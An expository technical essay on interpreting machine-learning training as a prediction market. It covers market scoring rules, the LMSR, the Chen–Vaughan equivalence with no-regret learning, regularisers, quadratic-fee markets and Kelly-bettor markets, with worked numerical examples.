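# Treating a trained model as a market among the data points and subnetworks that shaped it

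## The question and the ideas it needs

People set up prediction markets to get forecasts. Participants trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, and the price of a contract serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Training a machine-learning model is another way to get a forecast. An algorithm works through data and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its predictions. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) showed that certain markets and certain learning algorithms are mathematically the same.

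In a market of the right kind, traders who improve the forecast make money and traders who worsen it lose money, so the accounts show how much each trader contributed. If a training run resembles a series of trades, we can ask which data points and which parts of the network made money. Here "made money" is shorthand for a quantity that a researcher can compute from the model's error, or loss, on a held-out example called the evaluation example. A contributor is anything that receives credit for part of a training update, and its profit is the fall in that loss credited to it during the run.

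It is less obvious whether such accounts would reveal anything new. Researchers already watch the loss curve, the model's average loss plotted against training time, and it usually slopes down smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that this smooth curve hides many sudden drops, which blend together because they happen at different times. So they split the loss by example, then split each example's loss by the direction in which the parameters moved, and grouped examples whose curves dropped together. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping by per-example loss alone recovered the position of the digit that the model was predicting. Splitting by direction also recovered the skill of carrying.

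That is decent evidence that a more detailed breakdown of the loss can contain information the total lacks. It is not yet evidence for interpreting the model as a market, because the method involves no market and identifies the examples on which the loss falls, without showing which training examples caused the fall.

### Scores and trades

The simplest contract is a security that pays 1 if an event occurs and 0 otherwise. A trader who cares only about average winnings and thinks the event has probability *p* will buy at any price below *p* and sell at any price above it. This is why people often read the price as a collective probability.

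One can also pay for a forecast directly, with no trading at all. A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster according to the reported probabilities and the outcome that then occurs. The rule is proper if an honest report maximises the forecaster's expected payment, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Plenty of natural formulas fail this test. Suppose the payment is simply the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes 0.8 and reports *r* then expects 0.8*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*), which keeps rising until *r* = 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Paying the logarithm of that probability cures the problem. The logarithmic rule is

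$$s_i(p) = b \ln p_i,$$

where *i* is the outcome that occurred and *b* is a positive constant that sets the stakes.

The economist Robin Hanson joined the two devices because each breaks down where the other works. A conventional market needs people who want to trade on the same question at the same time, so it cannot draw out what a lone expert knows. A scoring rule handles the lone expert well but turns ten people into ten forecasts with no agreed way to merge them. Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) proposed a market scoring rule, in effect one scoring rule that people use in turn. There is a single public forecast *p*. Anyone may replace it with a new forecast *p′*, and once the outcome *i* is known, that person receives

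$$s_i(p') - s_i(p).$$

Each trader receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one. The trader cannot change the old forecast, so this payment acts as a fixed fee, and the trader still has an incentive to report honestly.

Suppose a trader using the logarithmic rule with *b* = 1 moves a public forecast from 0.5 to 0.8. If the event occurs, the trader earns ln 0.8 − ln 0.5 = ln 1.6 = 0.47. If it does not, the trader loses 0.92, because the probability assigned to that outcome fell from 0.5 to 0.2. A trader who believes the probability is 0.8 expects to gain 0.19. Moving the forecast to 0.7 would bring an expected gain of 0.17, and moving it to 0.9 only 0.15, so the honest move is the best of the three, as properness requires.

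Now let two more traders arrive. One moves the forecast from 0.8 to 0.9, the next drags it down to 0.6, and the event occurs. The three payoffs are 0.47, 0.12 and −0.41. They sum to 0.18, which is ln(0.6/0.5), the payoff for going from 0.5 to 0.6 in a single step. Every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the sum collapses like a telescope. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, writes this out for any number *T* of reports:

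$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[s_i(p_t) - s_i(p_{t-1})\right] = s_i(p_T) - s_i(p_0).$$

The market maker, an automatic counterparty that always quotes prices and accepts any trade at them, takes the other side of all these bets. It pays only for the total improvement from the first forecast to the last, however many people traded in between.

The total is exact, but its division among the traders depends on the order in which they trade. If the trader who wanted 0.9 had arrived before the one who wanted 0.8, the first would have earned 0.59 and the second would have lost 0.12. A trader's profit measures how much their trade improved on the forecast before it, not how badly the market would have done without them.

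Nothing in the cancellation requires the public object to be a probability. Abernethy and Frongillo (2011), in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, used this freedom to design an alternative to contests like the Netflix Prize, which offered a million dollars for a 10 per cent improvement in predicting film ratings and would have paid nothing for 9.9 per cent. In their mechanism the public object is a hypothesis *w*, which may be a vector of model parameters. Participants wager on changing *w* to *w′*. At the close the organiser reveals test data *X*, and each change earns

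$$L(w; X) - L(w'; X),$$

the amount by which it lowered the loss *L* on those data. A participant who knew the true distribution of the test data would maximise expected profit by moving *w* to a minimiser of the expected loss. The profits telescope as before, so the organiser pays out exactly the overall fall in loss, and collects money if the crowd has made the hypothesis worse. Abernethy and Frongillo do not require *L* to be convex in *w* (bowl-shaped, roughly, with no separate valleys), which is fortunate for anyone thinking of neural networks. They do recommend that participants deposit enough in advance to cover a bad bet, a precaution with no counterpart in ordinary training.

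### Prices from a cost function

Traders in a market scoring rule state probabilities, but an equivalent market has them buy shares instead, and most of the theory that links markets to learning uses this second form. Suppose there are *N* possible outcomes, each with a security that pays 1 if that outcome occurs. The vector *q* records how many shares the market maker has sold so far, with *q*ᵢ counting the shares of security *i*. A trader who buys a bundle *r* pays *C*(*q* + *r*) − *C*(*q*), where *C* is a convex function called the cost function. The price of security *i*, meaning the cost per share of a tiny purchase, is the partial derivative ∂*C*/∂*q*ᵢ. Chen and Vaughan require prices to be non-negative and to sum to 1. If they summed to less, a trader could buy one share of every security, collect 1 for certain and keep the difference.

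The logarithmic rule in this form is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR. Its cost function and prices are

$$C(q) = b \ln \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{q_j/b}, \qquad p_i(q) = \frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{q_j/b}}.$$

The earlier trade gives the same result. With *b* = 1, two outcomes and no shares sold, both prices are 0.5. Buying ln 4 = 1.39 shares of "yes" raises its price to 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 and costs ln 5 − ln 2 = 0.92. If the event occurs, the shares pay 1.39 and the trader gains 0.47; if not, the trader loses the 0.92. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, tabulate the same agreement for a series of trades on whether a hurricane will reach Florida.

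The constant *b* now has a second meaning, liquidity. A single share moves an even price to 0.73 when *b* = 1, but only to 0.5025 when *b* = 100. A larger *b* keeps prices steadier but exposes the market maker to larger losses, up to *b* ln *N* for an LMSR that starts from equal prices. Most large prediction exchanges today, including Polymarket and Kalshi, instead match buyers with sellers through an order book, which the mathematics of cost functions does not describe.

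### The vocabulary of learning

On the learning side, the setting closest to a market is learning from expert advice. In each round, an algorithm assigns weights that sum to 1 to *N* experts, which may be people, programs or fixed options. Every expert then incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and the algorithm incurs the weighted average of their losses. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. Regret is a relative measure because there are no assumptions about where the losses come from. As Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi explains in the foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019), the source of the data may even be an adversary, in which case there is no "true" expected error to aim for.

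Always following the expert that has done best so far looks sensible but can lead to large regret. If two experts have losses of 1/2 and 0 in the first round, and afterwards (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and so on, then in every round after the first this method picks the expert that loses 1. Over *T* rounds it loses about *T*, while either expert alone loses about *T*/2. The Weighted Majority algorithm instead gives each expert a weight proportional to $e^{-\eta L_i}$, where *L*ᵢ is the expert's total loss so far and η, the learning rate, controls how strongly the weights respond to losses. Its regret is at most η*T* + (ln *N*)/η for *N* experts. For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the best choice of η limits regret to about 303, or 0.03 a round.

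Neural networks learn by variants of gradient descent. The gradient of the loss, ∇*L*(θ), lists how fast the loss would rise with a small increase in each parameter, and the algorithm steps the opposite way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t).$$

In practice, each step uses the gradient on a small batch of examples. A small enough step lowers the loss on that batch but can raise it on other examples, which is how a data point can end up with a negative profit. Gradient descent has regret guarantees for convex losses, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so these guarantees do not automatically carry over to networks.

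A language model finishes its computation with one number, a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities: the probability of token *j* is $e^{z_j}$ divided by the sum of such terms over the whole vocabulary. Training then minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) lays out. If *y* is the correct token, the loss can also take the form that *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) uses,

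$$\ell = \ln \sum_{j} e^{z_j} - z_y,$$

and its gradient with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere. With three tokens at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second one correct, the gradient is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). A step against it in the logits raises the second and lowers the other two.

Cross-entropy is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. An update that raises the correct token's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.22, and the difference of 0.47 is what the trader earned for the same move. A model that starts with equal probabilities on 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8. Cross-entropy cannot go below zero, so all contributors together can earn at most 10.8 on one evaluation token. This is also the most an LMSR market maker with *b* = 1 and 50,000 outcomes can lose.

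Published results differ in what they treat as the traders, securities and market maker. In Chen and Vaughan's *Connections Between Markets and Learning*, experts correspond to securities and losses to trades. In *Interpreting prediction markets*, randomly drawn trader demands correspond to training samples. The traders in *Machine Learning Markets* are agents with their own beliefs, while *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop* describes firms that pass prices back from their outputs to their inputs. Any claim that training is a market must therefore state who trades, what they trade and who quotes the prices.

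## Choosing a market that matches the learning rule

A market matches a learning rule if its prices equal the learner's weights in every round. Chen and Vaughan build such a pair from almost any cost function by running an imaginary market inside the learning algorithm. Each of the *N* experts has a security, and the algorithm uses the current prices as its weights. After each round, the algorithm sells the market maker εℓᵢ shares of each security *i*, where ℓᵢ is expert *i*'s loss and ε is a small positive number that the designer chooses. Sales push prices down, so experts that do badly get less weight.

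Write $L_{t-1}$ for the vector of the experts' total losses before round *t*. The share vector at that point is $-\epsilon L_{t-1}$, and the weights are

$$w_{i,t} = p_i(-\epsilon L_{t-1}).$$

In this market, the learner is the market maker, and the trades are the losses with their signs reversed, wherever those losses came from. No participant has beliefs or wants to make money.

Prices can serve as weights only if they are non-negative and sum to 1. Chen and Vaughan prove that this holds exactly when the cost function is differentiable, never falls as the number of shares grows, and rises by *k* when traders buy *k* shares of every security. The last property makes sense because *k* shares of every security pay *k* whatever happens, so they should cost *k*.

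### From the market maker's loss to the learner's regret

Suppose for a moment that prices stayed still while a trade went through. In each round the market maker would then pay ε times the weighted average of the experts' losses, which is ε times the algorithm's own loss. Over *T* rounds it would spend ε$L_A$, where $L_A$ is the algorithm's total loss. In return it would hold ε$L_{i,T}$ shares of each security *i*, and only the shares of the outcome that occurs pay anything. The worst outcome for the market maker is the expert with the smallest total loss, since it holds the fewest shares of that security. Its loss in that case is

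$$\epsilon\left(L_A - \min_i L_{i,T}\right),$$

which is ε times the regret. So if the market maker can never lose more than *B*, the algorithm's regret can never exceed *B*/ε.

Prices do move during a trade, of course, and the rest of the proof deals with that. Chen and Vaughan call prices φ-stable if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial q_j}\right| \le \phi$$

at every share vector. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so no trade involves more than ε shares of any security. During one trade the prices can therefore shift by at most εφ in total. The shift builds up steadily from zero, which brings in a factor of one half, and it applies to at most ε shares of each security. The true charge thus differs from the charge at the opening prices by at most ε²φ/2.

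The bound on the market maker's loss is

$$\max_i q_{i,T} - \left[C(q_T) - C(0)\right] \le B.$$

Now put in $q_T = -\epsilon L_T$. The first term becomes $-\epsilon \min_i L_{i,T}$. The bracket, with its minus sign, is the money the market maker spent, which is at least $\epsilon L_A - T\epsilon^2\phi/2$. Rearranging and dividing by ε gives

$$L_A - \min_i L_{i,T} \le \frac{B}{\epsilon} + \frac{\epsilon\phi T}{2}.$$

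A larger ε shrinks the first term and inflates the second. The best compromise is $\epsilon = \sqrt{2B/(\phi T)}$, which makes them equal and yields

$$L_A - \min_i L_{i,T} \le \sqrt{2B\phi T}.$$

Regret per round therefore falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, even if an adversary picks the losses. Choosing ε this way requires knowing *T* in advance. If *T* is unknown, the algorithm can restart over periods that double in length, which Chen and Vaughan say increases the regret bound by only a factor of log *T*.

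For the LMSR, *B* = *b* ln *N*. The derivative of security *i*'s price is $p_i(1-p_i)/b$ with respect to its own shares and $-p_i p_j/b$ with respect to security *j*'s. The absolute values of these derivatives add up to at most 2/*b*, so φ = 2/*b*. At the share vector $-\epsilon L_{t-1}$, the LMSR's prices are the Weighted Majority weights with learning rate η = ε/*b*. The best ε gives $\eta = \sqrt{\ln N / T}$ and a regret of at most $2\sqrt{T \ln N}$. With ten experts and 100 rounds, the learning rate is about 0.15 and the bound is about 30.

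The bound does not depend on the liquidity parameter *b*, because raising *b* increases *B* and lowers φ in the same proportion, so the product *B*φ stays at 2 ln *N*. This is the standard bound for Weighted Majority, so the market interpretation does not improve the guarantee. But it does show that one half of the guarantee comes from the most a market maker can lose and the other from the cost of trading in lumps.

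On the alternating losses, with two experts and 100 rounds, always following the best expert so far gives a regret of about 50. Weighted Majority at its best learning rate, 0.083, never gives either expert more than 51 per cent of the weight on this sequence, and its regret is about 1.3. Its guarantee for two experts is a regret of at most 16.7, so the worst-case bound can be far above the actual regret on a given sequence.

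### The regulariser inside the cost function

Weighted Majority belongs to a larger family called Follow the Regularized Leader, or FTRL. An FTRL algorithm picks the weights that minimise past loss plus a convex penalty, the regulariser, which discourages extreme choices. To connect this family to markets, Chen and Vaughan use a second way of writing a cost function. A differentiable *C* is convex and has valid prices exactly when

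$$C(q) = \sup_{p}\left[\,p\cdot q - \alpha(p)\,\right]$$

for some convex function α (with a mild continuity condition), where *p* ranges over all probability vectors. The market's price vector is the *p* at which the bracket is largest.

The rest is substitution. At $q = -\epsilon L_{t-1}$ the prices maximise $-\epsilon\, p\cdot L_{t-1} - \alpha(p)$. Dividing by −ε turns this into a minimisation, so the weights are the *w* that minimise

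$$w\cdot L_{t-1} + \frac{1}{\epsilon}\alpha(w).$$

That is FTRL with α as the regulariser. Choosing a cost function and choosing a regulariser are the same decision.

If the regulariser α is zero, the cost function becomes the largest entry of *q*, the whole price sits on one security, and a tiny trade can move it to another. No finite φ describes such prices, and the learner always follows the leader, which makes it unstable. A steep α keeps prices near their starting point even when the evidence is strong. The range of α, its highest value minus its lowest, also caps the market maker's loss. For the LMSR, α is $b\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which runs from −*b* ln *N* at equal prices to 0 at certainty, so the maximum loss is the familiar *b* ln *N*.

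The same function links back to scoring rules. Chen and Vaughan show that, for a strictly proper rule with differentiable scores,

$$\alpha(p) = \sum_i p_i\, s_i(p),$$

the score that a forecaster with belief *p* expects from reporting honestly. A cost-function market and a market scoring rule related in this way pay traders the same profit for the same change in prices, so long as no price is zero. The regulariser of a learning rule thus determines a way to pay forecasters.

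Take the quadratic scoring rule, $s_i(p) = b\,(2p_i - \sum_j p_j^2)$. An honest forecaster expects $b\sum_i p_i^2$, so that is the regulariser. While all prices are positive, they follow the formula

$$p_i = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{q_i - \bar q}{2b},$$

where $\bar q$ is the average entry of *q*. A round of losses therefore changes weight *i* by −ε/(2*b*) times the amount by which expert *i*'s loss exceeds the average loss. The gradient of the learner's loss *w*·ℓ with respect to *w* is ℓ itself, so this is a step of online gradient descent, adjusted to keep the weights summing to 1. Weighted Majority multiplies weights, whereas this rule adds to them and subtracts from them.

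Chen and Vaughan derive a regret bound of $N\sqrt{T}$ for it. For ten experts and 100 rounds the bound is 100, which guarantees nothing because no one could lose more than that. Much of the slack comes from their estimate of φ. They use *N*²/(2*b*), but adding up the derivatives of the price formula gives only (*N* − 1)/*b*. With this smaller value, which does not appear in their paper, their theorem gives a bound of about 40. The logarithmic market still has the better bound, and its advantage grows with the number of options. For 50,000 options, its bound is about $6.6\sqrt{T}$, compared with $316\sqrt{T}$ for the other market using the smaller value of φ.

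The quadratic market can also diverge from ordinary projected gradient descent once a price reaches zero. Suppose two experts start with equal weights, a loss of 1 moves half of the total weight, and expert 2 loses three rounds in a row. Ordinary projected gradient descent moves all the weight to expert 1 in the first round and ignores the next two losses. If expert 1 then loses once, the weights return to a half each. In the market, expert 1 would have to lose three times to restore equal weights, because the share vector includes all three of expert 2's losses. The market therefore corresponds to lazy projection, a version of gradient descent that keeps the full sum of past losses. Anyone describing an actual training run as a market needs to check which version the code uses.

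### Prices that are not probabilities

So far every security has paid 0 or 1. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2012), in *Efficient Market Making via Convex Optimization, and a Connection to Online Learning*, allow any bounded payoffs and any number of outcomes, including infinitely many. They also derive the cost function from a property they call path independence, which means that a bundle costs the same however a trader splits up the purchase. If this property holds, the price of every trade must equal the increase in some function *C*.

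The market must also meet four more conditions. Prices must exist at every share vector, and buying a bundle must never lower its price. No trade may guarantee a profit in every outcome. Traders must be able to bring prices as close as they like to any coherent belief. Together, these conditions imply that *C* is convex and that the possible prices fill the convex hull of the payoff vectors (the set of all their weighted averages), so each price is an expected payoff.

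One example is a market on where a satellite will fall to Earth. Three securities are enough, one for each coordinate of the landing point, and the possible prices form a solid ball. A separate security for every landing point would be unworkable because there are infinitely many of them.

The matching generalisation for learners is more useful here. Instead of weights that sum to 1, the learner may choose a vector *w* from any bounded convex set, and its loss in a round is ℓ·*w*. This covers the parameters of a convex model, such as linear regression. For a convex loss *f* and any rival parameter vector *w*\*,

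$$f(w) - f(w^*) \le \nabla f(w)\cdot(w - w^*).$$

An algorithm can therefore use the gradient in place of ℓ, and any bound on regret measured with the gradients also bounds regret measured with *f*.

Abernethy and colleagues give special attention to the regulariser $R(x) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert x - x_0\rVert^2$. With it, the market's prices are $x_0 + q/\lambda$ away from the boundary of the permitted set. If each round's gradient is treated as a sale, *q* is minus the sum of past gradients, and the prices are the parameters that gradient descent reaches from $x_0$ with learning rate 1/λ. The starting prices $x_0$ are the model's initial parameters.

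λ is the market's depth, the amount of trading it takes to move a price. The gap between the cost of buying a bundle *r* and the proceeds from selling it is at most $\lVert r\rVert^2/\lambda$. If $x_0$ is at the centre of the permitted set, the market maker's maximum loss is λ/8 times the square of the set's diameter. Doubling λ halves the learning rate and the bound on the gap, but doubles the maximum loss. Abernethy and colleagues prove that no market in their class with the same worst-case depth has a smaller maximum loss, which is a good reason to prefer the quadratic form.

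One drawback is that its prices can stick at the boundary. A security that pays at most 1 may reach a price of 1, and then nobody can gain by buying it. The LMSR's prices approach 0 and 1 but never reach them, because the slope of its regulariser grows without limit near the boundary, although the regulariser itself stays finite.

Even with matching prices, the learner's account and the market maker's account differ slightly. The learner's loss in a round depends on the weights before the losses arrived. The market maker charges for the price movement as well. In the earlier LMSR example, the "yes" shares that cost 0.92 would have cost only 0.69 if the price had stayed at 0.5. The extra 0.22 (after rounding) is the Bregman divergence of *C*, the gap between a convex function and its tangent line:

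$$D_C(q+r, q) = C(q+r) - C(q) - \nabla C(q)\cdot r.$$

*Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (Nueve and Waggoner, 2025) shows that when trades arrive in a continuous stream of tiny pieces, the regret of continuous-time FTRL exactly equals the market maker's worst-case loss. Real training takes finite steps, so the correspondence is only approximate, with an error that shrinks as the steps get smaller.

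### Replacing curvature with a quadratic fee

The main proposal in that paper concerns the charge for price movement. Nueve and Waggoner split the ordinary payment into the opening price of the bundle plus the divergence, and replace the divergence with a simple quadratic fee:

$$\text{payment} = p\cdot r + \frac{L}{2}\lVert r\rVert^2.$$

Here *L* is an upper limit on the curvature of *C*, which ensures that the fee is never smaller than the divergence it replaces. (It is unrelated to the losses above.) A trader with belief μ chooses *r* to maximise the expected payout μ·*r* minus this payment. With ordinary Euclidean length, setting the derivative to zero gives

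$$r = \frac{\mu - p}{L}.$$

The trader buys in proportion to the difference between belief and price. This is a step of gradient descent with learning rate 1/*L* on *C*(*q*) − μ·*q*, whose gradient is *p* − μ. Measuring length differently gives other kinds of steepest descent.

Suppose *b* = 1 and *L* = 1, the price of "yes" is 0.5, and a trader believes the probability is 0.8. In an LMSR, the trader would move the price straight to 0.8. With the quadratic fee, the trader's best trade is to buy 0.3 shares of "yes" and sell 0.3 shares of "no", which moves the price only to 0.65. Three more traders with the same belief would move it to 0.71, then 0.75, then 0.77.

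Four of the usual market conditions survive. Prices still exist everywhere and can still come close to any belief, and a bundle still costs at least as much the second time a trader buys it. No one can make a sure profit, since every trade costs at least what it would in the original market. For the same reason, the market maker's worst-case loss on any fixed list of trades is no larger than in the original market. The weakened condition is incentive compatibility, the property that a trader's best move is to set the price equal to their belief. Nueve and Waggoner prove an incremental version, in which a sequence of traders who share a belief brings the price to that belief in the limit. When they simulated traders with budgets of 0.01, prices still reached the shared belief, but more slowly.

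The quadratic market also lacks path independence. A trader who buys the bundle in the example and immediately sells it back loses 0.09, whereas in an LMSR the two payments cancel. The quadratic market reproduces the gradient step, but a trader's profit no longer exactly equals the fall in loss. If the event occurs, the trader who moved the price from 0.5 to 0.65 earns 0.21, although the logarithmic loss fell by 0.26. The ordinary cost function is therefore better for a ledger whose entries must add up to the total improvement.

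Nueve and Waggoner's theorem is about traders, but it is closely linked to language models. Let μ put probability 1 on the correct token, and let *C* be the LMSR cost function with *b* = 1. Then *C*(*q*) − μ·*q* is the cross-entropy loss, with the share vector in place of the logits. In the earlier three-token example, with *L* = 1, the trader sells 0.7 shares of the first token, buys 0.8 of the second and sells 0.1 of the third. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 would make the same changes to the logits. A real network changes its logits only by changing its parameters, so this describes the last layer of the calculation, not the whole update.

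Two conditions of the convergence theorem also fail in this case. The theorem's convergence rate requires the function to have a finite minimum, but certainty about one token puts the minimum at infinity. More seriously, the theorem assumes that all traders share one belief, but different training examples move the model in different directions. Nueve and Waggoner suggest that choosing among disagreeing traders at random would amount to stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random sample of data at each step, but they leave the analysis to future work.

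Quadratic charges on movement are familiar in optimisation. Gradient descent chooses the change Δθ that minimises $\nabla L(\theta)\cdot\Delta\theta + \lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2/(2\eta)$, which has the form of the trader's problem with a fee of 1/η in place of *L*. *Non-Convex Market Makers* (Cotton, 2026) extends this correspondence to other common devices. A trust region, which forbids steps beyond a certain size, corresponds to an infinite fee outside a band. Weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero, corresponds to a participant that always quotes zero. Cotton cautions that the correspondence holds for penalty terms and not for whole statistical procedures, so it helps explain what each device does but doesn't prove that a training run is a market.

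### What the theorems assume

The cost function must be **convex** for the learning rule to be FTRL. The bound $\sqrt{2B\phi T}$ does not require convexity; valid prices, stability and a limit on the market maker's loss are enough. Cotton shows that convexity is also unnecessary for preventing sure profits; it is enough that the average price of every possible purchase lies within the range of possible payoffs. Without convexity, though, buying a security can lower its price.

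If the learner's own loss function is not convex in the parameters, the inequality that let gradients stand in for losses can fail. A model may settle in a local minimum, where the gradient is zero, while a lower minimum exists elsewhere. Its regret measured by gradients then stops growing, but its true regret rises by the same amount every round. Neural networks have this problem because their losses are not convex in the parameters, and a well-behaved cost function does not fix it.

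**Bounded losses** limit the size of each trade. Chen and Vaughan require expert losses between 0 and 1, and Abernethy and colleagues require loss vectors of length at most 1. Rescaling handles any other known limit, but the regret bound grows in proportion to that limit. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

The requirement of **stable prices** excludes learners that switch abruptly between options. In the LMSR, a larger *b* makes prices more stable, but the proofs take *b* to be fixed, and practitioners usually vary the learning rate during training. The analogous change, varying *b* while the market is open, can lose the market maker money. Suppose a trader pays 0.72 for 1.39 shares of "yes" in an LMSR with *b* = 10 and no shares sold. If the market maker then switches to *b* = 1, the trader can sell the shares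 back for 0.92, a sure profit of 0.20.

Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning*, close this loophole with a fee that covers the largest possible fall in the cost function at each switch. They treat several liquidity levels as experts and learn how to mix them, using a signal that weighs the price impact of trades against the market maker's exposure. Under some conditions on the early rounds, the regret against the best sequence of levels grows no faster than $\sqrt{T\log T}$. A market can therefore change its liquidity and remain sound, but this result does not show that the learning-rate schedules used in practice correspond to their rule. Changing the learning rate leaves the loss function the same, so the falls in loss recorded in a ledger for an evaluation example still add up.

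### Matching rule to market

The form of the update is the best guide to which market to choose. If the algorithm multiplies weights by a factor that depends on their losses, the LMSR fits. If it adds multiples of a gradient, a quadratic regulariser fits, and the remaining choice is whether the accounts should follow an ordinary cost function or the quadratic fee. Other regularisers cover many more algorithms. *Computing Optimal Regularizers for Online Linear Optimization* (2024) places FTRL within mirror descent, a family of methods that generalise gradient descent by changing how they measure distance, and counts many modern learning algorithms as variants. Optimisers whose next step depends on the path taken so far, such as gradient descent with momentum, do not fit a fixed cost function. In Cotton's account, they correspond to market makers whose quotes depend on the history of trades.

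In the table, *K* is the learner's permitted set of vectors, and each maximum is over the vectors available to the learner.

| Learning rule | Cost function | Regulariser | Role of the liquidity parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Majority | $b\ln\sum_j e^{q_j/b}$ | $b\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$ | Learning rate is ε/*b* |
| Gradient descent on expert weights, with lazy projection | $\max_p\,[p\cdot q - b\sum_i p_i^2]$ | $b\sum_i p_i^2$ | Learning rate is ε/(2*b*) |
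| Gradient descent on a convex model's parameters, away from the boundary of *K* | $\max_{x\in K}\,[x\cdot q - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert x-x_0\rVert^2]$ | $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert x-x_0\rVert^2$ | Learning rate is 1/λ |
| Any other FTRL rule | $\max_{x\in K}\,[x\cdot q - R(x)]$ | *R*, strictly convex | Scaling *R* up slows learning and raises the market maker's possible loss |
| Gradient descent on shares, or on logits in the LMSR case | Any convex *C* with curvature at most *L*; traders pay $p\cdot r + \frac{L}{2}\lVert r\rVert^2$ | The α belonging to *C*, which determines prices but not the size of a step | Learning rate is 1/*L* |

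## Deciding who the traders are

In Chen and Vaughan's construction, the learning algorithm places every trade and the experts own nothing. In another family of results, the predictors trade with their own money. Each starts with some wealth, which takes the place of the learner's weights, and bets according to its beliefs. Richer predictors move the price further, so each one's winnings and losses determine its influence in the next round.

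### Kelly bettors and Bayes' rule

A trader who bets all their money on every favourable gamble maximises expected winnings, but over many gambles will almost certainly go bankrupt. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) assume instead that traders follow the Kelly criterion, which means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. In the long run, this makes wealth grow faster than any other strategy would.

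Suppose a trader with wealth *w* and belief μ buys *r* shares at price *p*, where a negative *r* is a bet against the event. The trader will have *w* + (1 − *p*)*r* if the event occurs and *w* − *pr* if it does not, and so maximises

$$\mu\ln\left(w + (1-p)r\right) + (1-\mu)\ln\left(w - pr\right).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$r = \frac{w(\mu - p)}{p(1-p)}.$$

This market has no market maker, so purchases and sales must balance. When the trades of all the traders sum to zero, the factor *p*(1 − *p*) drops out. If total wealth is 1, what remains is

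$$p = \sum_i w_i\mu_i.$$

The clearing price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Substituting *r* into the two outcomes gives a trader's wealth after settlement, which is *w*μ/*p* if the event occurs and *w*(1 − μ)/(1 − *p*) if it does not. This is Bayes' rule, with a trader's share of the money as the prior probability that this trader is right.

Two traders with equal wealth give an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, so the price is 0.6. The optimist stakes 0.25 of the total money on the event and the pessimist stakes 0.17 against it, and each stake buys 0.42 shares of its side. If the event occurs, the optimist ends with 2/3 of the money and the pessimist with 1/3. If it does not, the optimist ends with 1/4 and the pessimist with 3/4. The next price would be 0.67 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, even though neither trader's beliefs have changed.

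Over many rounds these factors multiply. Let *L* be the total logarithmic loss of the market's prices and *L*ᵢ that of trader *i*'s beliefs. The trader ends with wealth $w_i e^{L - L_i}$, where *w*ᵢ is the starting wealth. Nobody can own more than all the money, so this is at most 1, and therefore

$$L \le L_i + \ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

With ten equally wealthy traders, the market's loss exceeds the best trader's by at most ln 10 = 2.3, however many rounds it runs. The Weighted Majority guarantee for ten experts allowed an excess of 303 over 10,000 rounds. Each trader's wealth is proportional to $w_i e^{-L_i}$, which is the Weighted Majority formula with a learning rate of 1, although Beygelzimer and colleagues do not describe it that way. But Weighted Majority incurs the average of the experts' losses, whereas the market incurs the loss of the traders' average forecast, which is never larger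 for the logarithmic loss. The proof for the market also needs no upper limit on losses, so it covers cross-entropy.

A trader's wealth measures how much better its forecasts have been than the market's. But traders here can win money only from one another, so their profits sum to zero even when the price improves in every round. For the profits over a training run to add up to the fall in loss, a market maker must pay traders for the improvement.

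Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders who bet repeatedly on an event with probability 0.5. Each trader had a fixed belief about that probability, chosen at random between 0 and 1. The price closely followed the frequency of the event so far. In one run, the event occurred in 10 of the first 15 rounds. The distribution of wealth across beliefs then matched the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for an unknown probability after the same evidence, with a peak near 2/3.

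### The best trader or the best mixture

That market did well because some of its traders had beliefs near the truth. Suppose instead that the only traders are the two who believe 0.8 and 0.4, and the event occurs in 60 of 100 rounds. An equal mixture of their beliefs would forecast 0.6, the observed frequency. But the pessimist, who believes 0.4, has a slightly lower logarithmic loss than the optimist and holds 91 per cent of the money after 100 rounds, so the price has moved to 0.43. The bound still holds, but it compares the market with the best single trader, and here a combination of the two is better than either.

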